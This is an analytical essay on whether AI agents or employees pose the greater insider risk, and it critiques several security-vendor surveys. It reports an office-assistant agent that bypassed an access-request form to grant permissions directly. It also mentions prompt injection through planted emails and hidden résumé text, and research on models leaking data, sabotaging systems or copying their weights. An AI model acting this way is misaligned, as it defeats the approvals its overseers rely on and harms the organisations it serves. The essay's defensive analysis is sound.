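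Gautam also answers the objection that programs have held powerful credentials for decades. He argues that companies can't secure agents the way they secure ordinary software, for which a security team usually starts with a list of the program's components. An agent connects to data and acts on someone's behalf, and a list of its components won't show which actions it will choose. A payroll program with too much access runs the same steps every month and leaves the excess unused, whereas an agent with the same account might use any of it.

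Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, makes a similar argument about agents that improvise. His example is OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident supports the claim that agents can take steps nobody planned. But OpenAI's agents were outsiders at Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how agents compare with a company's own staff.

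Other critics accept that agents are dangerous but deny that the danger is new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If a company has let every employee open the salary files, an agent working under an employee's account can open them too, but a person made the original mistake. The best reply is that the manager who left the files open may deserve the blame, but the agent still makes the mistake more dangerous because it can read all the files in a minute and send them to a stranger.

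In SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs the insider-risk vendor Above Security, also denies that AI is a new category of insider risk. He thinks a company can deal with people and agents in a single programme. Someone who considers agents the greater threat can agree with him, because one programme can cover threats of very different sizes.

The hardest criticism to answer is that this view rests on fear rather than losses. Its defenders can cite a SailPoint survey, reported by the business news site CFO Dive, in which 80% of organisations said their agents had already performed unintended actions. This is evidence of actual events, but an unintended action isn't necessarily a loss. SailPoint also didn't ask the same organisations how many of their employees had made a mistake at work, a figure that would presumably have been close to 100%.

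## The view that employees remain the greater threat

Many security professionals still worry more about employees than about AI agents, though they don't necessarily think agents are safe. They argue that an agent works with access and instructions that people gave it, so much of the risk it poses comes from people's poor decisions. Surveys by the technical publisher O'Reilly, by Gurucul and by the password management company 1Password appear to support them.

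### The people who set up the invoice agent

The accounts manager chose the manufacturer's invoice agent and gave it access to a mailbox, an administrator created its service account, and somebody set the limit for unapproved payments at $10,000. Nobody took responsibility for reading its logs. If a planted email then costs the company $9,400, any of these people could have prevented or reduced the loss. In IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*, TJ Marlin, chief executive of the AI security firm Guardrail Technologies, similarly attributes the biggest incidents to agents with too much access and employees who trust AI-generated actions, rather than to rogue systems.

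Companies are often careless in deciding which agents to run and what access to give them. Palo Alto Networks found that 43% of organisations had discovered agents or automated workflows running without security approval in the previous 12 months, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (2026). Approved agents can also have poorly managed access. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% of organisations use a shared or generic service account for agents, 31% let agents work under an employee's identity, and 36% give agents their own identity. A shared account needs enough access for every program that uses it, so an agent using one probably has permissions its task doesn't require.

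Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least popular option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security firm Illumio blames companies' reluctance to disrupt a useful new agent. He says they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

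Government advice also focuses on the access organisations give agents. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand strongly recommend against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

However, few of the people who make these decisions resemble the careless clerk respondents probably picture when asked about negligent insiders. BlackFog, a cybersecurity firm, commissioned a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers in Britain and the United States. According to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*, nearly half said their organisation had exposed sensitive information through AI, and 77% of those said the exposure involved a tool the company had approved. A clerk who pastes a contract into such a tool may be careless, but a manager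 chose the tool and may have set no technical limit on what staff could enter. The argument from delegation is therefore stronger as a claim about people in general, including the executives who answer these surveys, than as a claim about ordinary staff.

### O'Reilly's two 49% figures

O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* reports how many named each of these as a main concern:

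- data leaking through commercial AI tools: 49%
- staff trusting AI output that nobody has checked: 49%
- AI-generated phishing: about a quarter
- prompt injection: 11%

These shares add up to about 134%, so respondents could evidently name more than one. Only about 23 of the 209 named prompt injection. That low figure supports the view that employees are the greater threat as much as the two high ones do, because prompt injection is the main way an outsider could turn an agent against its owner. Mike Loukides, O'Reilly's vice president of content strategy, thinks the figure is too low and cites research that found hidden text aimed at AI systems in roughly one résumé in a hundred.

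The first 49% concerns suppliers as well as employees. Help Net Security describes the worry as employees pasting company data into AI tools, but a supplier can also cause a leak. Loukides doubts that AI companies will keep their promises not to train models on business customers' documents. If a supplier broke that promise, an employee who had used an approved account would have done nothing wrong.

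The second 49% fits the argument better, and there is evidence that the problem is common even among specialists. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) describes a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS. AI guidance had misdirected two thirds of practitioners at least once in the past year, and 9% more than twenty times. Non-specialists would presumably do no better. But each of these mistakes required both a wrong answer from the AI and a person who believed it.

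In O'Reilly's separate ranking of agent risks, respondents worried most about agents that hold excessive permissions or have no obvious owner, followed by poor monitoring. These are failures by people to manage agents properly, so the ranking supports the argument from delegation better than either 49% figure does. It covers only the risks of agents, though, so it doesn't rank them against employees.

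The worry that respondents name most often can depend on the options a survey offers. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a survey of over 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Asked what worried them most, respondents most often named the data that flows through an AI system while it runs and the credentials that agents use. The options seem to have been parts of AI systems, with none for employees. O'Reilly's respondents could choose employees' behaviour and often did, so the two results don't conflict.

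Surveys give mixed evidence on whether clear rules reduce employees' unapproved use of AI. O'Reilly found that 17% of respondents at companies with a comprehensive AI policy described such use as widespread, compared with 35% where the policy was basic. The figure was similar at companies with no policy, so a basic policy seemed to achieve almost nothing. A survey by the business resilience firm IO, reported in Entrepreneur UK's *Employee AI misuse emerges as major security risk*, gives less reason for optimism. Organisations with at least 250 employees were more likely than those with under 100 to have a formal, enforced policy (46% against 36%), but they were no less likely to say that staff had built AI into workflows without the security team's knowledge (24% against 21%). O'Reilly's comparison is more direct because it sorts companies by policy instead of size, but companies that write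 thorough policies may also spend more on training and monitoring.

The gap between 49% and a quarter would be too wide to be chance in a random sample of 209, but O'Reilly's sample probably wasn't random. The web form for O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, which looks like the same survey, opens by asking only whether cybersecurity is part of the person's job. O'Reilly has less at stake than a security vendor in whether agents or employees rank first, but it sells training, and only 7% of its respondents said they had no skills gap.

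### Gurucul's three kinds of insider

Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report*, produced with the research publisher Cybersecurity Insiders, has a larger sample of 725 IT and cybersecurity professionals. Negligent insiders ranked first at 74%, ahead of compromised accounts at 65% and malicious insiders at 59%, according to Security MEA.

Gurucul says the 74% of organisations rank negligent insiders as their "top concern". That can't be literally true of all of them, because the three shares add up to 198%. Respondents must have chosen about two of the three on average, so the result shows only that negligence worries more of them than malice does.

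The published ranking doesn't include agents. Gurucul reports separately that 88% of respondents were concerned about agents acting as insiders. The survey can't rank agents against employees unless the questionnaire offered agents as an option and Gurucul left them out of its announcements. Even if agents were on the list, a respondent worried about the invoice agent's excessive access could have chosen "negligent insiders", because a manager had granted that access.

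The survey also found that 94% of organisations think AI is increasing their insider risk. According to Gurucul, 74% of organisations call the increase moderate or significant. Someone who considers employees the greater threat can accept these figures, because AI gives careless employees new ways to make mistakes. Gurucul itself promotes both views. Its page is subtitled "The Year AI Became an Insider" but lists negligence as the primary threat. The company sells software that monitors both people and machines, so it doesn't need to choose between the two views.

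Defenders of this view can cite incidents as well as worries. In a survey by the security firm Trellix, people accounted for 72% of insider incidents on average and AI for 28% (Help Net Security, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 2026).

### How both camps can claim 1Password's 63%

An earlier survey's finding about employees could easily be mistaken for one about agents. 1Password commissioned the research firm OpinionRoute to survey 200 security leaders in North America. *New research uncovers four security challenges caused by unmanaged AI access* (2025) reports that 63% of them said the biggest internal threat was that staff had "unknowingly given AI access to sensitive data". 1Password adds that malice isn't the issue, and its main example is staff who put company data into tools that may use it to train public models.

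Security Boulevard's *Survey* reported the same 63% under a headline that called AI agents the "Biggest Threat to Cybersecurity". In the article's text, the threat is still employees, but they give access to "AI agents", where 1Password's post has only "AI". The headline omits the employees. It also omits the word "internal", which would rank agents above external attackers such as criminal gangs.

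The change from AI to agents matters because a chatbot can leak a customer list it receives but can't use it to log in anywhere. 1Password treats unmanaged agents as a separate problem and warns that employees may be giving agents their credentials. Fifty-six percent of the leaders estimated that 26% to 50% of their AI tools and agents were unmanaged.

Even with Security Boulevard's wording, people who worry more about employees and people who worry more about agents could both cite the result as support. Suppose the accounts manager gives the invoice agent access to a mailbox, forgetting that it contains letters about salaries, and the agent attaches one to a reply to a supplier. The first group will point out that the manager didn't check the mailbox, and the second that the letters had caused no harm for years until an agent read them. Both are right, since the leak required the manager's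 carelessness and the agent's mistake. The 63% are worried about that combination, but their answer doesn't show which part worries them more.

Dave Lewis, 1Password's global advisory CISO, worries about both employees and autonomous agents. He told Security Boulevard that staff routinely paste sensitive data into chat interfaces without reading the licence terms, and that criminals are targeting agents because one compromised agent could compromise an entire process.

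A pollster could separate the two by keeping the mistake the same and changing who receives the password. For example, the pollster could ask security leaders whether they would worry more if the manager gave the mailbox password to a temporary worker or to an agent.

### The temp and the agent

People who fear agents more can accept that careless delegation is a human act and still hold that the agent determines how much damage follows. If a manager carelessly gives a temp access to a mailbox, the temp might read fifty messages in an afternoon and would probably stop at a letter marked confidential. If the manager makes the same mistake with an agent, it could read all 40,000 messages and act on any of them.

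Permissions limit how much damage an employee or agent can do. Companies have long given employees too much access, mostly without serious consequences, because employees leave most of it unused. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai, chief executive of the security firm Sequretek, explains that this is partly because an employee may recognise that a permitted action falls outside the job, whereas a company can't assume that an agent will do the same.

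Michael Scott, chief information security officer at the data access company Immuta, goes further in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026). Employees usually collect excess permissions gradually, as they change roles or join temporary projects, and security teams know how to look for that. An agent might work for several employees with different permissions, or create a second agent to do part of a task. It can also finish a job in a way that nobody anticipated when granting the access. If Scott is right, a manager could grant access with reasonable care and still be unable to foresee what it would allow.

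Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a small case of this. Developers were testing an AI office assistant that filed access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form within seconds and tried to grant the access directly through the permissions system. Nobody had told it to do this, but somebody had left that system accessible to it, so the case doesn't refute the argument from delegation. Still, a human assistant in the same job would more likely have looked for the owner's deputy.

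Such surprises don't seem to be rare. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, about a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares said one had accessed data it shouldn't have or started an unapproved action. It is hard to know how many of these agents acted unforeseeably and how many were set up carelessly, because 62% of the respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place.

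Faulty records may also make employees look worse than they are. Help Net Security reports that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens, and that 40% of organisations have been unable to reconstruct what an agent did. If a log shows that an engineer deleted a database, the engineer may have had nothing to do with it. Security leaders who rank employees first based on such logs could be blaming people for some of what agents did.

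The argument from delegation also risks proving too much. If every threat belongs to whoever made the first mistake, outside attackers are hardly a threat either, because programmers write the flaws they exploit and clerks often open the emails that let them in. The argument is easier to defend as advice about prevention. A company can quickly narrow an agent's permissions but can't do much about how the underlying model behaves, so it should put its effort into the people who grant access. That advice holds even if agents cause the largest single losses, so a manufacturer that feared its invoice agent more than its clerks would have just as much reason to follow it.

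## Polls that make respondents choose between agents, insiders and outside attackers

A security chief can rank agents above employees, or employees above agents, and still fear outside criminals most. Few surveys allow that answer. Arkose's survey item compared agents only with employees, and the Dark Reading poll had no option for insiders. Exabeam, which sells software that looks for unusual behaviour by people and AI agents, has come closest to listing agents, insiders and outside attackers together.

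### Exabeam's two polls

In June 2026, Exabeam polled 134 cybersecurity professionals who visited its booth at Infosecurity Europe, a trade show in London. According to Exabeam's *AI Is Helping Security Teams* (2026), 40% named outside attackers as the greatest threat to their organisation, one in four named AI agents and autonomous systems, and 9% named malicious insiders. Exabeam said agents "ranked similarly to compromised insiders" but gave no figure for compromised insiders. The three published shares leave 26% of respondents, so about 25% probably chose compromised insiders.

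A year earlier, Sapio Research had surveyed 1,010 cybersecurity professionals around the world for Exabeam. Exabeam announced that 64% considered insiders, whether malicious or compromised, a greater risk than external actors. Stastny and Häufel (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agents Are Fueling the Insider Risk*, a slide presentation by two Exabeam directors, break that figure down:

| Greatest threat | 2025 survey (1,010 people) | 2026 booth poll (134 people) |
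|---|---|---|
| Outside attackers | 36% | 40% |
| Compromised insiders | 22% | about 25% |
| Malicious insiders | 42% | 9% |
| AI agents and autonomous systems | no figure | about 25% |

Exabeam's announcements paraphrase both questions instead of quoting them. The 2026 release uses the phrase "single greatest" threat, so visitors evidently had to pick one. For 2025, the press release calls insiders "a greater risk", the slides call them "a more serious risk", and Exabeam's *From Human to Hybrid* (2025) calls them "more dangerous". The three 2025 shares add up to 100%, which suggests that the question offered only three options and that none of them was for agents.

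Both lists also seem to have lacked an option for negligent insiders, although Stastny and Häufel's own slides name them as one of three traditional types. A respondent who worried most about a clerk emailing the customer list to the wrong address had to choose something else. This omission is serious because negligence was the most common insider worry in Gurucul's survey.

### The case for outside attackers

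Years of breach data support respondents who rank outside attackers first. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, found outsiders behind 88% of breaches and insiders behind 12%, down from 18% the year before. Outsiders have led in all 19 editions, partly because every company has more people outside it than inside, and partly because organised criminal groups can repeat the same routine against one company after another.

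AI also helps attackers. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's findings that attackers used AI in one in four breaches over the past year and that the average cost of a breach rose from $4.99 million to $6 million.

Two of the other threats listed in Exabeam's poll can also originate with an outsider, who may compromise an insider or plant instructions for an agent. Those two options and outside attackers together drew about 90% of the votes. A respondent who judges threats by who initiates them could reasonably put outsiders first in most of these cases.

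But breach counts measure how often breaches happen, not how much damage they do, and Verizon notes that a malicious employee can occasionally do more damage than an outside attack. Verizon also counts an event as a breach only if data reaches someone unauthorised, so it wouldn't count the loss if the manufacturer's invoice agent paid the same bill twice. The data end in November 2025 and exclude anything agents have done since.

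### How insiders can have 59% or 34%

Whether insiders or outside attackers ranked first in the booth poll depends on whether agents count as insiders. If they do, the insider share is 25 + 25 + 9 = 59%, well ahead of the 40% for outside attackers. Without agents, the insider share falls to 34% and outside attackers lead.

Most CISOs would probably accept the larger figure. Help Net Security reports that 78% of the 600 CISOs in Trellix's survey include agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Exabeam's chief AI officer, Steve Wilson, also says insiders "aren't just people anymore".

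Compromised insiders raise the same difficulty. Verizon classifies a breach by who is behind it, and its rules state that an attacker who gets in through a business partner doesn't make the partner responsible. If the same rule applies to a clerk whose password a thief has stolen, the thief's crime belongs with the outside attacks:

| Way of counting | Insiders | Outsiders | Agents, if separate |
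|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, agents as insiders | 59% | 40% | |
| 2026, agents separate | 34% | 40% | 25% |
| 2026, agents separate, compromised insiders as outsiders | 9% | 65% | 25% |
| 2025, as Exabeam counted | 64% | 36% | |
| 2025, compromised insiders as outsiders | 42% | 58% | |

Exabeam's 2025 headline was that insiders had overtaken external attackers. Under Verizon's rule, the same answers put external attackers ahead by 16 points.

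### Why the two polls don't form a trend

It is hard to believe that the share of professionals who fear malicious insiders most fell from 42% to 9% in a year, as the polls would imply if read as a trend. In the same booth poll, 46% of visitors said insider threats had increased over the previous 12 months and only 4% said they had decreased.

Exabeam's booth poll added an option for agents, which must have drawn votes from the others. It also polled different people in a different way from the 2025 survey. About 78% of the booth visitors were based in the UK and Ireland, while the 2025 survey covered four regions. According to heise online's *Study*, insiders came first for 70% of respondents in the Middle East, 66% in North America and 64% in Europe. In the Asia-Pacific region and Japan, 48% named outsiders, which leaves 52% for insiders. A change in the regional mix could therefore move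 the result by up to 18 points even if opinion within each region stayed the same.

Geography can't be the whole explanation, though, because Europe's figure in 2025 was 64%, the same as the global one. European concern about insiders has since fallen to 34% if agents are counted separately, or to 59% if they are counted as insiders.

Exabeam could have measured the change properly by drawing the 2025 and 2026 samples in the same way, then randomly giving half of the 2026 respondents the old list of three options and the other half the new list of four. Comparing the first half with the 2025 respondents would have shown how opinion had changed, and comparing the two halves would have shown which options lost votes to agents.

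### What 134 answers can show

The shares represent small numbers of people. About 54 visitors chose outside attackers, 34 chose agents and 12 chose malicious insiders. If the 134 were a random sample of security professionals, the margin of error on the gap between two options would be

margin = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of respondents. This margin is wider than the margin on either share alone, because each respondent has only one vote and a vote gained by one option may be a vote lost by the other. The formula gives these results:

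- Outside attackers lead agents by 15 points, with a margin of about 13. The true lead could be as small as 2 points or as large as 28.
- Agents lead malicious insiders by 16 points, with a margin of just under 10.
- Outside attackers lead the two kinds of human insider combined by 6 points, with a margin of more than 14, so either could be ahead.

Outside attackers' lead over agents is barely large enough to count, and under a common rule of thumb it would be a tie. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) advises readers not to call one bar on a chart bigger than another if their 95% ranges overlap. The ranges here overlap slightly, at 31.7% to 48.3% for outside attackers and 17.7% to 32.3% for agents. The rule is stricter than the formula, but a lead that passes only one of the two tests is a weak basis for a headline.

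The 134 respondents were not a random sample, because each had chosen to attend the show, stop at Exabeam's booth and answer. Exabeam's slogan is "Stop Insider Threats. Human or AI." Someone who works mainly on ransomware may well have gone to another company's booth instead. If so, the poll overstates the profession's concern about insiders and agents and understates the lead of outside attackers. The bias could also run the other way, and there is no way to estimate it from the answers. Polling four times as many booth visitors would halve the margins of error but would not reduce the bias.

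Exabeam acknowledges that the poll is a snapshot that reflects "participant sentiment". The headline of one news article, *AI agents emerge as top cyber threat, Exabeam finds* (Tarre, 2026), ranks agents first, although the article itself correctly reports that outside attackers led with 40%.

The 2025 survey had a much larger sample, of 1,010 respondents. If the sample were random, the margin of error on its 64% would be about 3 points, but a large sample isn't necessarily representative. heise online finds it somewhat reassuring that most respondents worked for organisations with more than 500 employees, but that doesn't show how Sapio recruited them.

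### People who agree with both sides

Arkose asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement, rather than making them choose between threats as Exabeam did. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) that some people agree with whichever claim a survey gives them. They asked one group of Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. When a comparable group heard the reverse claim, about 57% agreed. The claims contradict each other, yet the two shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with either one.

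Arkose reported that 87% of respondents agreed that agents with valid credentials were a greater insider threat than employees. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any claim, probably inflated this result, but it's unlikely to have created the majority. Suppose that 17% of respondents would have agreed with any claim of this kind and the other 83% said what they thought. The remaining 70% who agreed would then be 84% of those who said what they thought. That group would be evenly divided only if 74% of all respondents would have agreed with anything. Arkose could have checked for acquiescence by giving half its respondents the claim that employees are the greater threat.

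Arkose's 87% is harder to reconcile with Exabeam's booth poll. The 34% of visitors who chose a human insider ranked that kind of insider above agents. Even if everyone who chose outside attackers would have put agents second, at most 66% of visitors ranked agents above every kind of human insider, 21 points below Arkose's figure. The compromised insider option may again be the best explanation. Visitors who chose it may have been thinking of a thief who steals a password, and could still have considered agents worse than employees. If they all did, the maximum rises to about 91%, and the two polls no longer conflict.

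### The sponsor's influence

A sponsor can influence a survey without inventing answers, because it chooses the subject, wording, options and headline. Exabeam's 2026 announcement leads with AI and doesn't mention the 40% figure for outside attackers until the fourth paragraph. Exabeam sells behaviour analytics, and its 2025 announcement calls this "the foundational capability" for detecting insider threats and warns that just 44% of organisations use it. Darktrace launched a product for monitoring AI agents on the same day as its survey, according to BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks*.

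Sponsors also like to ask security staff whether their bosses take the sponsor's subject seriously enough. The answers are much alike:

- Exabeam, which sells behaviour monitoring: 72% said executives underestimate the risk from insiders.
- Trellix, which asked about managing insider risk: 74% said their board doesn't clearly understand the risk.
- Keyfactor, which sells digital identities for agents: 55% said top executives don't take the risks of agents seriously enough, as BetaNews' *Only 28 percent of firms think they can prevent damage* reports.

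All three results may be right, but security staff have a reason to say yes when asked about any threat, because worried executives approve bigger budgets. None of the three announcements reports a question on whether security staff overestimate the danger.

Visitors to Exabeam's booth also knew who was asking, whereas a research firm such as Sapio can keep its client's name out of a questionnaire. How much this knowledge affected the visitors' answers is unknown, and Exabeam could measure the effect only by asking similar people the same question without its name attached.

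The company sells protection against insiders, human or AI, so it had little to gain from publishing the finding that outside attackers came first. That finding deserves more trust than the 2025 result, which suits the company's business and needs more support from other sources.

### Likely, costly or merely new

Even an unbiased respondent has to decide what "greatest threat" means. Suppose the manufacturer's clerks make ten mistakes a year that cost $3,000 each, its invoice agent sends $200,000 to a thief once every five years, and ransomware costs it $3 million once every fifty years. The average yearly losses are $30,000 from the clerks, $40,000 from the agent and $60,000 from ransomware. The clerks are the most likely to cause a loss, while ransomware causes both the largest single loss and the highest average loss. The agent ranks first on none of these measures, but it's the newest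 threat and the one the manufacturer understands least, so the security chief may worry about it more than the other two.

Respondents seem to give weight to novelty. In O'Reilly's survey, 55% had encountered AI-generated phishing in the past year, more than any other AI-assisted attack, yet only a quarter listed it among their main concerns. Help Net Security reports that Mike Loukides of O'Reilly suspects familiarity explains the gap, because employees regularly get phishing training and filters stop many of the emails. Respondents may be right to rank phishing low, since a common attack that rarely succeeds isn't much of a threat. But his explanation also means that a threat can rank low because defences against it are good, or high because respondents have little experience with it.

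Other surveys measure preparedness. The accounting and consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Half of the security and technology executives placed attacks on AI systems among their five biggest gaps in preparedness, more than chose any other threat, according to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026). This doesn't show which threat those executives consider greatest, because a company can be badly prepared for a minor threat.

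PwC's top-five share also doesn't distinguish first place from fifth. A threat that everyone ranked fifth would score 100%, while a threat that half the sample ranked first and the other half ranked sixth would score 50%.

### A question that would produce a ranking

A better survey would start with options that don't overlap. *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 55% of more than 1,800 leaders surveyed by the security firm ExtraHop named "AI agents, agentic infrastructure and generative AI applications" as their biggest attack-surface risk. That is more than twice the share that chose agents in the poll at Exabeam's booth, but ExtraHop's option combined agents with the systems that run them and with generative AI applications such as chatbots.

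The options could instead separate who started the harm from whether an agent carried it out. For the manufacturer, that would produce eight:

| Who started it | No agent involved | Agent involved |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider | A criminal breaks in through a software flaw; or, as a separate option, uses a clerk's stolen password | A planted email makes the invoice agent pay a thief |
| An employee, on purpose | A clerk replaces a supplier's bank details with his own | A clerk tells the agent to pay a company he secretly owns |
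| An employee, by mistake | A clerk emails the customer list to a stranger | A clerk enters the wrong payment limit, and the agent pays bills that needed approval |
| Nobody | | The agent pays the same bill twice |

The question should also specify the measure, the period and the organisation, as in "Which of these will cost your organisation more in total over the next 12 months?" Respondents would see two options at a time, in random order. Pew Research Center's *In a Politically Polarized Era, Sharp Divides in Both Partisan Coalitions* has an example of this kind of question. Respondents had to choose either good diplomacy or military strength as the best way to ensure peace, even if they would have agreed with each statement on its own. Among Americans, 73% chose diplomacy and 26% chose military strength.

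Eight options can be paired in 28 ways, too many to ask a busy security chief about, but each respondent could compare ten pairs and the pollster could combine the results. An option that beats each of the other seven ranks first. If agents beat employees, employees beat outsiders and outsiders beat agents, there is no single ranking, and the pollster should report that instead of forcing one.

Respondents should then estimate, for each option, how many incidents they expect and what an average one would cost. These estimates would separate likelihood from severity. They would also resolve the classification problem because expected losses, unlike first choices, can be added together. A booth visitor who picked outside attackers may have thought that malicious, compromised and AI insiders would together cost more, but neither the 59% nor the 34% reflects that opinion. With estimates in dollars,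 a reader could count a stolen password or a deceived agent as either an insider or an outside threat and see how the totals change.

The pollster could draw names at random from a professional body's membership list, follow up with people who don't reply, and publish the response rate. Results from companies that use no agents should be reported separately, since their staff can only guess. The sample must also be large enough to detect the differences that matter. If 25% of respondents put one threat first and 20% put another first, the gap exceeds its margin of error only with about 690 respondents or more. A vendor could still pay for the poll, provided that it published the full questionnaire before collecting any answers.

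## The view that agents are one more kind of insider

Some practitioners think it is a mistake to rank agents against insiders, because an agent with a company login is already an insider. To them, the comparison is like asking whether accountants are more dangerous than employees. Most of the CISOs in Trellix's survey also count agents as part of insider risk. However, Cybersecurity Ventures' *Insider Threat Cybersecurity Needs to Go Above and Beyond*, an article that promotes an insider-risk vendor, reports that only a small share of organisations class agents as equivalent to human insiders. Both findings may be right, since a company can count agents as part of insider risk without believing that they behave like people.

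### Two premises about access and harm

Pistillo and colleagues argue that agents are one more kind of insider. Their memorandum covers AI models in high-stakes work, mainly inside US government agencies and their contractors. Their argument has two premises, one for each part of their definition of insider risk.

The first premise is that AI models have authorised access. The US Department of War now runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Access can also include a special understanding of an organisation, which a model may gain by scanning its network for weaknesses.

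The second premise is that models can do harm with this access. Pistillo and colleagues match behaviours seen in research settings to what human insiders already do. A model that covertly reports classified information to outsiders would be leaking it, and one that tampers with a system would be committing sabotage. If a model copied its own weights, the numbers that make it work, to an outside computer, that might count as theft of government property. Harmful mistakes also count, because the official definitions cover unwitting harm.

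Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the insider risk from such models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. They mean that the effects are alike, because a secret does the same damage whether an analyst or the analyst's agent discloses it. They don't claim that a model has loyalties or grudges.

The premises do imply that models are a kind of insider. Even a critic who doubts the laboratory results on sabotage has to accept this, because everyone agrees that models make mistakes. In their conclusion, Pistillo and colleagues go further and call models indistinguishable from human personnel, which is too strong. An arsonist and a faulty heater can both burn down a factory, and the same hoses will put out either fire, but the threat of prison works only on the arsonist. One of the paper's examples is an insider who kept secret papers at his home and in his car.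 RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* points out that most AI systems have little ability to act on physical objects, so they couldn't do that.

### American rules for "a person"

Pistillo and colleagues found that most US insider-threat rules refer to "a person", while the rule for cleared contractors defines insiders as "personnel". An agency that followed such rules literally could vet an analyst, monitor her network activity and intervene if she seemed likely to become a threat, but none of these measures would necessarily apply to an agent that opened the same files. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap and suggest that it may make models a higher risk than people, whom insider programmes already cover.

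This is a ranking of the risk that remains after precautions. Suppose an agency's staff would cause $10 million of damage a year without an insider programme, and the programme prevents 70% of it, leaving $3 million. Agents outside the programme are the higher risk if they cause more than $3 million, so they could rank first while being much less dangerous than unsupervised staff. The memorandum doesn't estimate the damage from either staff or agents.

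Agencies can still take precautions despite a gap in the insider rules. The Department of War had to authorise agents before they could work with its sensitive data, and an agency can impose other controls on software. The ranking would be temporary if the government took the advice of Pistillo and colleagues to test models in the jobs they will do, monitor them continuously and define which behaviour disqualifies them from access.

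### Venables's five stages

In companies, the same view takes the form of a proposal to oversee staff and agents together. Phil Venables, a former chief information security officer of Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, discussed the idea at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. He has a five-stage model of how insider-risk programmes mature. Aviv Nahum of the vendor Above Security, which hosted Venables at its booth, describes the stages in a column for SC Media (2026). They might work as follows if the manufacturer's invoice agent emailed a list of suppliers' bank details to a stranger:

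| Stage | What the programme can do | What it would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data control | Recognise that a sensitive document is leaving | A file of bank details is on its way out, but not who sent it or why |
| 2. Telemetry and visibility | Collect more data and apply fixed rules to it | The account, the time and the recipient |
| 3. Behavioural baselining | Compare activity with what is usual | The account has never sent such a list before |
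| 4. Behavioural investigation | Reach a verdict backed by evidence | An email from outside asked for the list, and nobody at the company approved it |
| 5. Organisational risk intelligence | Find weaknesses in the organisation before anyone exploits them | Months earlier, that several programs and people shared the account |

Nahum reports that most programmes get stuck at the third stage, because unusual behaviour isn't necessarily risky, and that almost none have reached the fifth.

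The table would need no changes if a clerk had sent the list after falling for the same email. Nahum writes that the question for a person or an agent is "What does it do, and should anyone care?" A joint programme could also catch incidents that involve both a person and an agent. If a clerk tells the invoice agent to pay a company he secretly owns, separate teams monitoring staff and agents may each see nothing unusual.

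A joint programme would have more trouble deciding what to do next. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said at the same event that some security problems need cooperation between IT, legal and HR departments, and Nahum counts insider risk among them. HR has a large role when the suspect is an employee but almost none when it is an agent. The number of agents could also overwhelm a programme built for employees. Nahum's column puts active agents at 28.6 million in 2025 and projects more than 2.2 billion by 2030, about 77 times as many.

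Both men have a commercial interest in the subject. Nahum sells insider-risk software, which customers with a single programme for humans and agents could also use on their agents. Venables is now a partner at Ballistic Ventures, where he focuses on young cybersecurity firms, according to Alice's *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*.

Findlay Whitelaw, field CISO at Exabeam, takes a similar position. "Insider risk hasn't disappeared, it has evolved," she says, and security teams now protect "trusted identities, whether they're human or AI". In *The Autonomous Insider*, her colleague Hempel (2026) describes this as a change from older models of insider threats, which always had a person somewhere in the chain, even if a thief had stolen that person's password. Yet Exabeam's booth poll listed agents separately from human insiders.

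### How far an agent resembles an employee

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer have examined the analogy in more detail than most, and neither works for a security vendor. Martin used to run the British government body that became NPSA, and Mercer does research at the Alan Turing Institute. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), they define a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ..." and argue that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

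Martin and Mercer find many similarities between employees and AI systems. Both can be harmful when they arrive or become harmful later, both tend to accumulate access, and outsiders can manipulate both. But Martin and Mercer also warn that comparisons between people and AI are dangerous, and that pre-employment checks, such as a search for criminal records, have no direct equivalent for an AI system.

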